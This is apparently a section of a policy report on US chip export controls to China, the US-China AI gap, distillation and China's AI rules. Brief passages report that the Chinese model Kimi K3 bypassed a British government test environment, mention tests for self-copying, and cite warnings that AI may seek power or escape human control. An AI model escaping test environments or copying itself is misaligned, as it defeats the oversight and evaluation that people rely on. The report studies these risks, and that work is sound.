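With the diffusion rule, the Biden administration tried to control the world market for AI chips. The rule let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries and shut out China. David Feith, who had been responsible for technology on Trump's National Security Council, thinks there were good reasons to drop it. But in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he adds that Biden's officials had folded an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the new rule, which Trump's officials stopped enforcing without formally replacing. For about a year, a Chinese company's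 branch in Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump had said no Chinese buyer should have. BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

The Trump administration lifted its ban on H20 sales to China within three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in July 2025 that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The H200 was a bigger concession, because its performance score of about 15,800 is more than six times the H20's. Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A Taiwanese company makes the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way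 to China so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) took these figures from a House committee's report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

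Few of the chips arrived, mainly because Beijing withheld permission for large imports. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. BIS can still license H200s, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

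### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also obtained computing power without licences. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with the same processing power as the H200 but less memory. The middle estimate is about 660,000, a third of China's total AI computing power.

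By that estimate, BIS approved more computing power in about six months than smugglers had delivered in the previous years. If 660,000 H100-equivalents was a third of China's total, the total was about 2 million, and the approved chips would have increased it by more than 40%. So far, Beijing's reluctance to import those chips has done more than BIS to protect the American lead in computing power.

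In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nvidia had long denied that smuggling was a problem. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 about smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps, Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales". At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

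Senators asked Huang mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He told the senators that Nvidia obeys the export rules but can't control where its chips go after it sells them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on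 17 December.

Renting chips abroad was mostly legal because American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia. A rule that BIS issued in mid-November 2026 restricts this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, and that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent had already complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed.

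Feith treats the smuggling as evidence that the controls work, since nobody would go to such trouble for chips that China could make itself. The argument is persuasive about the demand for American chips, but if a third of China's computing power was smuggled, the controls have held China back much less than the written rules suggest.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's case depends on software as well as chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to other chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to switch. If they can't buy them, they will make their software work on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Huawei could then sell a complete system abroad, and Nvidia would face a strong competitor everywhere.

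An Nvidia spokesperson said that "every model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he supports export controls in principle. However, he argues that offering China weaker chips would drive buyers away without holding Beijing back, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

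American Global Strategies and the Action Plan expect the lead to last for the same reason. The argument is somewhat persuasive for countries that are free to choose. In China, it holds only if the government lets companies become dependent, and Beijing has restricted H200 imports to prevent that.

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then sell that model around the world in competition with OpenAI, so dependence on American chips doesn't create dependence on American models. Feith thinks Nvidia's market share in China is the wrong measure of success, because selling more chips there could help Chinese cloud and model companies take customers from American ones elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if American chips met demand inside China, Huawei would have more of its own chips to export.

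Selling AI chips to China could give Washington leverage, since it could threaten to stop sales in a crisis. A cutoff would block future deliveries, but the chips China already had would keep working.

Some Republicans were sympathetic to Huang when he visited the Senate in December 2025. Senator Mike Rounds told Fortune (2025) that people at Nvidia understood that it was an American company and that export controls mattered for national security. John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, skipped the meeting. A year later, senators from both parties were calling for subpoenas of Nvidia's board.

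### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Huang's warning about driving buyers away has some support. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips already dominated the market when the first H200s reached China in August 2026. A protected home market gives Huawei revenue and customers who will find the faults in its software.

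Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It started Made in China 2025, its main industrial plan, and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. Feith points out that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, none of which faced comparable American controls. His examples show that China can build an industry without American controls to provoke it, but they don't show whether the controls affected how fast it built its chip industry.

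Output figures are better evidence. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. Another analysis, cited by Anthropic, forecasts that Huawei's output will equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Even if the controls did speed up Chinese chipmaking, it is growing more slowly than American chipmaking.

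Both sides may be partly right, because the United States restricts both chips and the machines that make them. Restricting chips increases demand for Huawei's products, while restricting the machines limits how many Huawei can supply. The most advanced of these machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the United States and the Netherlands have kept them out of China since 2019. China also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei can therefore take most of its home market while Chinese developers remain short of computing power.

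Anyone who accepts Huang's warning about chips has a reason to support tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Feith thinks these controls may matter most, and complains that China still buys enormous quantities of slightly older equipment from Japanese, Dutch and American companies.

### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the lead in months, by finding the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI therefore estimated the gap at about eight months.

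Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and every model to top it since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so this comparison is close to one between China and America, though not the same.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 narrow cybersecurity skills. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the results (Clark, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage of performance rather than in months (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

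| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models, on cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
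| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May |

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for tests they know, so the figure from private tests is probably a better measure of general ability.

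Percentages are harder to interpret, because on a test where the best models score close to 100, the last 3 points may take longer to gain than the previous 15. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. The difficulty of comparing percentages with months is one reason why two assessments from the same spring could differ. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found the gap between the two countries' best models largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026), while CAISI found a gap of eight months.

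These estimates are mostly based on released models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so comparisons of public models may have understated the American lead. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

The estimates also change quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one test of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model did less well in CAISI's preliminary tests, and The Decoder reported that it was far behind on exploiting software flaws. CAISI warned that this result was less certain than its others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months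 behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The United States has therefore held the lead for more than three years, but China has usually matched each American model within months. Whether a seven-month lead is long enough depends on what the model is used for. Anthropic says that with Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country that gets such a model first can repair its software before an enemy has the same tool, but seven months is a short time to design and build a new aircraft.

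### Three different gaps

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chip production. American companies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Huawei, but Chinese developers also use bought, smuggled and rented American chips, and they use their computing power efficiently. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so holding back any one Chinese company would achieve little.

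Either the United States or China could lead in adoption, meaning how widely people and companies use AI. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Low prices help Chinese models spread. Kimi K3, for example, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general test of text and cost 40 per cent less. Chip controls can slow the adoption of Chinese models by making it harder for Chinese companies to serve many users, but a country can run a cheap model on older chips.

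People who argue about "the lead" are often talking about different gaps. Huang's argument is strongest on adoption, since it concerns which technology the world's developers use. Anthropic's argument is about computing power, which the company expects to decide the other two gaps.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, tightens controls on chip-making machines, and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does not act or it loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then uses AI so widely in its economy and armed forces that the American lead gives no security advantage.

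The argument starts from the claim that computing power has produced most of the past improvement in AI. Chinese developers can make up for a shortage of computing power with better methods, but finding those methods takes experiments, which also require computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, the company with more chips will be able to run more of them. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

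Anthropic rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but thinks a long lead would give democracies time to set rules. It also fears that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate and would push companies to release models too quickly, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

A rough calculation can test whether a 12-month gap is realistic. It assumes that leading developers use about four times as much computing power each year, and that nothing else affects progress. Having a third less computing power would then put a country about three and a half months further behind. If nobody had smuggled chips into China, the average gap of seven months might now be ten or eleven. To be 12 months behind, China would have to lose about 44 per cent of its computing power. Ending both smuggling and remote access could plausibly achieve that, but a 24-month gap would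 require a loss of about 86 per cent, or a large benefit from AI systems that do research.

The calculation probably overstates what new enforcement could do, because the smuggled chips are already in China. But it leaves out distillation, and Anthropic thinks stopping that would also lengthen the lead.

Critics say Anthropic's position serves its own business. David Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and chip controls and a ban on distillation would weaken those competitors. The company also needs a great many chips, so it benefits if Chinese companies can't bid for them.

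The charge fairly describes Anthropic's interests, although the company also gave up revenue in 2025 when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. Nvidia's interests are the opposite, and Nvidia was wrong about smuggling. Outsiders can check much of what Anthropic claims about computing power, since Nvidia and Huawei publish their chips' specifications and plans. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead deserves more suspicion because nobody can check it yet.

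### How a lead leaks

A rival can also catch up by learning from the leader. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that followed OpenAI's o1, shows how several ways of catching up can combine. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with its weights and an account of its methods. The company had said that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion, according to Gul.

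Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the first rule. The rule was meant to keep such hardware from China but allowed it. The $5.6 million figure also left out earlier research and experiments. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so the release did not begin a steady advance to parity.

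R1 helped American developers too, because anyone could read about its methods and run it. Publishing a model shares its developer's lead with everyone, and much of the progress shared through open-weight models now comes from China. Publication also can't be undone. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of ...".

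American companies block Chinese users, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy an American model through distillation first opens thousands of accounts under false identities. It then asks the model questions that require a valuable skill, such as writing code or solving a problem in steps, and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. It counted 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 for each false account.

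Distillation can't replace the main part of training. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train the model underlying R1. The answers are most useful near the end of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model a skill that cost rival companies a great deal to develop. Only Anthropic can fully check its count of the answers, but it says that Chinese experts openly discuss the practice. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model.

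Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, which suggests the law is currently uncertain. It also wants American companies to share information about attackers with one another and the government. Feith complains that by June 2026 the administration had done little more than publish a memo criticising the practice.

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model instead of an imitation. Secrets about chips and training methods are also valuable. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI supercomputers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in its software. No single defense stops all of them, and precautions such as limiting access to the weights may slow researchers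 down.

These leaks weaken the case for speed. Suppose an American company needs 12 months to build its next model, and a Chinese competitor copies each American model six months after its release. If dropping a safety rule lets the American company finish in nine months, the competitor has its copy after 15 months instead of 18. The lead is still six months, but people defending hospitals and power grids against the new model have three months less to prepare. If the company keeps the rule and better security delays the competitor by three months, the lead grows to nine.

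If the competitor instead works independently, it would finish after 18 months whatever the American company did, and dropping the rule would lengthen the American lead from six months to nine. Real Chinese developers work partly on their own and partly from American models, and Anthropic says their progress depends on those models. The more it does, the less the United States gains by working faster without guarding its laboratories.

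## China's own rules for AI

The acceleration argument assumes that China's rules do not slow its AI developers. David Sacks treated this as obvious in January 2025, when Chinese regulators had been registering AI products for almost three years. But most Chinese rules control what AI products tell the public, and few deal with weapons, hacking or models that copy themselves, all of which Biden's order covered.

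### Four sets of rules

China has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has instead issued binding rules for one kind of product after another. Between them, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describe four main sets:

| In force from | What the rules cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
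| March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend posts, videos or products | Register the algorithm, and don't use it to manipulate opinion |
| 2023 | Synthetic media, such as swapped faces and cloned voices | Check users' real names and label the content |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Use lawful training data, pass a security assessment, and keep answers consistent with "core socialist values" |
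| September 2025 | Text, images, audio and video made with AI | Add one label that people will notice and another in the file's metadata |

The CAC softened the generative AI rules before they took effect. Its April 2023 draft covered all generative AI services, including those not offered to the public, and required "true and accurate" training data. Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime objected. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, the final version applied only to services for the public in China and asked providers to take effective measures to improve their data. Chinese companies evidently also lobby against regulation, sometimes successfully.

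Regulators do enforce the rules that remain. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke them, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

### From security assessment to launch

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the approval process from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. (The name is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) For a public chatbot such as Baidu's ERNIE, the steps are roughly these:

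1. The company registers its algorithm with the CAC, which is largely a formality. Baidu registered ERNIE twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.
2. The company assesses the model's security under a national standard. It sends regulators the results, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for annotating training data.
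3. It gives the CAC's provincial office an account on the unreleased chatbot. Officials question the chatbot, or may pay outside testers to do so. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
4. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the company can launch. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.
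5. Officials stay in contact with the company after the launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

Two scholars quoted in Bit Wise disagree about how this process works. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a registration system, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks officials run it more like a licensing system. The interviews support Sheehan's view, since officials can delay a launch for as long as they like. A company can't formally fail, so it keeps adjusting its model until it passes or gives up. Because the CAC publishes only successful filings, outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

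Tech Jack Solutions estimates that the filing takes three to six months for a company with its own model, and two to three months for an app that runs on a model someone else has filed. The firm advises on compliance, so its figures are only a rough guide.

The CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024. By the end of 2025 it had accepted 748, including 446 that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, plus 955 apps running on filed models, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The pace rose from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to about 50 in 2026, so the process has not stopped new products from launching. But most of the filings are not for frontier models, and growth in small chatbots is weak evidence of how the rules affect DeepSeek.

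A wait of three to six months is longer than any wait that American state laws impose on frontier developers. Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed about seven months behind American ones on average, though by the usual reasoning against those laws, such a wait should have seriously damaged Chinese AI. Zhou Li notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis.

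The wait probably doesn't slow Chinese developers much, because they can keep working during it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the 2023 rules cover public services but not internal research and use. A company can train its next model while officials question the current one, and Bit Wise thinks some companies may launch abroad first. Filing could still slow developers down. Without it, they might be five months behind instead of seven, and the number of filings doesn't rule this out.

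### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Officials don't publish what they test for, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political content to come first. The national standard for the company's own assessment lists 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and unreliable service. An earlier version, which Georgetown University's CSET translated, includes guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history. It also includes a general instruction for providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. A chatbot could apparently pass without being tested on whether it can help design a virus.

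*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. It recommends that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and publish plans for dealing with them, which is close to what California already requires.

Chinese officials have nevertheless written about these dangers in some detail, and a few laboratories have begun to test for them:

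| Danger | Official guidance | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, revised in 2025, lists the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a risk | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed limits and named tests that measure knowledge useful for such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Guidelines of September 2025 tell providers how to prepare for attacks that use AI | DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models but not published the results |
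| Loss of control | The framework warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-copying, again without publishing |

The framework is not binding. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that its section on loss of control was nevertheless strengthened in 2025 by adding the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In February 2025 the government also put AI security incidents on the same national watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

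The Shanghai proposal works much like the safety frameworks of American companies. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can stop further development or release. Separately, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues do not report any penalty for breaking the pledge.

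China may adopt firmer rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) also describes a planned mandatory standard for agents. Such rules are needed, since Kimi K3 bypassed a British government test environment in August 2026.

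China gives its officials much more power before a launch than American states do, but asks companies to disclose much less about catastrophic risk. California's law also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which China's 2023 rules don't. That difference may matter most in a race to AGI, because if AI systems begin to automate AI research, they will do so inside laboratories.

### A promised law and a warning in the Party's journal

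On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. The agency also wants safety standards and ethical rules that cover the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Wang said developers should disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. He also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to reduce the burden on companies, according to Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026).

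Rules that cover a model's whole life could apply to its development, which the present rules leave out. But the law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research on it, and the planning agency had already made a similar promise in July. The November announcement is good evidence that officials want a law, but weaker evidence that they will have one soon or that it will deal with frontier risks.

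Two weeks later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually blunt essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wants governments to draw safety red lines and keep AI under human control at all times. President Xi had used nearly the same words about human control in Shanghai in July.

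According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The essay asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and it attacks countries that impose export controls and treat every aspect of AI as a national security matter. Chinese leaders could therefore fully accept the essay's warnings and still see faster Chinese development as part of the solution.

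### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. The national AI plan does not mention AGI, and a programme called AI Plus aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and schools. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive turned researcher, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that only one or two Chinese laboratories think about AGI the way American ones do. In his account, the government hardly knew about DeepSeek until its models became famous, and at first scolded the company for giving such a good model away.

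The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. Officials who agree with him have little reason to copy American spending. Some people in official circles also advocate caution. Interviewed for the state-run newspaper China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should come first.

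Company leaders, however, increasingly talk like their American competitors. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to a post by jacquesthibs, who thinks that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Such statements help companies in both countries raise money and hire researchers, so they are poor evidence of when anyone will succeed. But they show that Graylin's "one or two" may be out of date.

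Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip in order to create demand for domestic chips. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, think this is the clearest sign that China is not racing all-out to build AGI. They argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that a government that put having the best models above everything else would not turn down better chips.

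This is strong evidence against a sprint but weaker evidence against a long race, in which a government might accept slower progress now in exchange for a chip supply that Washington can't cut off later. Beijing may also have given up less than it seems. Graylin himself says that a Chinese food-delivery company trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Huawei chips, and that the model was only a few months behind American ones. The companies that applied to buy H200s clearly wanted them, so the restraint came from the government.

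Military work is harder to assess, because China invests heavily in military AI while its diplomats at the United Nations have urged governments to be cautious with it. Those appeals are weak evidence of restraint, since China can make them without limiting its own work. But armies can use AI to fly drones or pick targets without AGI, so a military programme shows that China wants to use AI in war, not that it is racing to build AGI. The 2023 rules would not slow such a programme, because they apply only to services for the public.

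Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and warn that an American race could provoke a Chinese one. Most of the evidence about government policy supports them. That evidence is less informative about companies, and the lack of a state programme behind Zhipu won't reassure Americans who fear losing to the company itself.

### The same argument in Chinese

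Chinese officials and newspapers have their own version of the national security argument. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing down frontier AI in September 2026, the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editors wrote that his real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry also objected, and the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) described its objection as a response to fearmongering.

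The suspicion has some basis. Along with a slower pace, Amodei wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back Chinese companies in particular. From Beijing, it could easily look as if an American company wanted everyone to stop while it was ahead.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic was protecting its business. Sacks made a similar charge a year earlier. American and Chinese opponents of Anthropic's proposals therefore distrust the company for the same reason, while each side treats the other country's progress as a threat.

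Fear of American models also supports an argument in China for building more capable AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Chinese developers say that open-weight models help defenders because security teams can inspect and change them. This reasoning resembles the American argument that a country needs the best models before its enemies get them.

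But in these examples, the Chinese writers object to foreign limits on China rather than to Chinese safety rules. The Global Times used safety to argue for access, saying that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. American advocates of acceleration more often cite China as a reason to drop rules at home. The difference may be partly political, since a Chinese company can't spend millions on advertisements that call a regulator unpatriotic.

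The two versions can also reinforce each other, as in a security dilemma. If American officials dismiss Chinese safety talk as propaganda and Chinese editors dismiss American safety talk as an attempt to contain China, neither government gets credit for restraint. Each can then cite the other's response as proof that slowing down would be foolish.

### Whether American rules would be one-sided

Graylin and Rosenwasser identify two fallacies in American AI policy: that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and that America can't regulate AI at home because China will not. They concede that heavy-handed rules can freeze a young industry and protect its largest companies, and they partly blame over-regulation for Europe's lack of frontier companies. But they argue that China has combined review before release with fast progress for years, and that if the United States was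 waiting for China to regulate first, "the reciprocity had already been there".

They compare the United States, the European Union and China on seven kinds of policy. They rate China's rules as enforced on all seven and the EU's on three, while none of the American ones earns that rating. Four of the seven bear most directly on AI developers:

| Policy | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
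| Review of frontier models before release | Phasing in, through voluntary federal tests and state laws | Phasing in, with testing and incident reports for the riskiest models | Enforced, through security assessments and filing |
| Registration and labelling | Phasing in, mainly in California | Enforced | Enforced |
| Developers' liability for harm | Phasing in, through lawsuits and state laws | Phasing in, under new product liability rules | Enforced, with providers responsible for what their models produce |
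| Energy for data centres | Phasing in | Phasing in | Enforced, through state control over where companies build |

The comparison shows that Chinese companies do operate under rules, but it exaggerates how closely those rules resemble the ones Americans are debating. China's filing system, which mainly covers political content, is rated higher for frontier review than California's rules on catastrophic risks. The last row counts Beijing's policy of steering data centres to regions with plenty of power as regulation, although the policy probably speeds up construction. The ratings record whether a government has a policy in force, not whether that policy makes anyone safer from a dangerous model.

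There are two stronger reasons to doubt that Chinese restraint would match American restraint. First, the CAC blocks chatbots that embarrass the Party, but no published rule requires it to block one that passes the political tests and can help with an attack on a power grid. Second, Chinese restraint might not last. China is behind, and a country that is behind loses little by praising caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team has no reason to cut its precautions until it is close enough to win, so China's behaviour when it is seven months behind may be a poor guide to its behaviour when it is two months behind. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down.

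The rules themselves give good support to the doubt about shallowness. The doubt about what happens at parity is only a prediction. But a government that censors chatbots to protect its own power has a strong selfish reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, and it would still have that reason if China drew level. The CAC also has a working system for testing products before launch, and could add questions about viruses and hacking much faster than Congress could create a regulator.

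Sacks's premise that the rival will not restrain itself is false as he stated it, since Chinese developers have made rapid progress while officials review their products. We don't yet know whether it is also false for frontier risks. Beijing has not yet required the kind of testing that American safety advocates want, and a filing process that developers can work through doesn't show how much a rule that halts training would set them back. An American test of whether models can help with biological weapons may therefore have no Chinese counterpart for some time. The test could still be worth having, because it would protect Americans from American models whatever Beijing did, but its supporters can't count on China to accept the same delay.

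## The Pentagon's push for speed and its dispute with Anthropic, 2026

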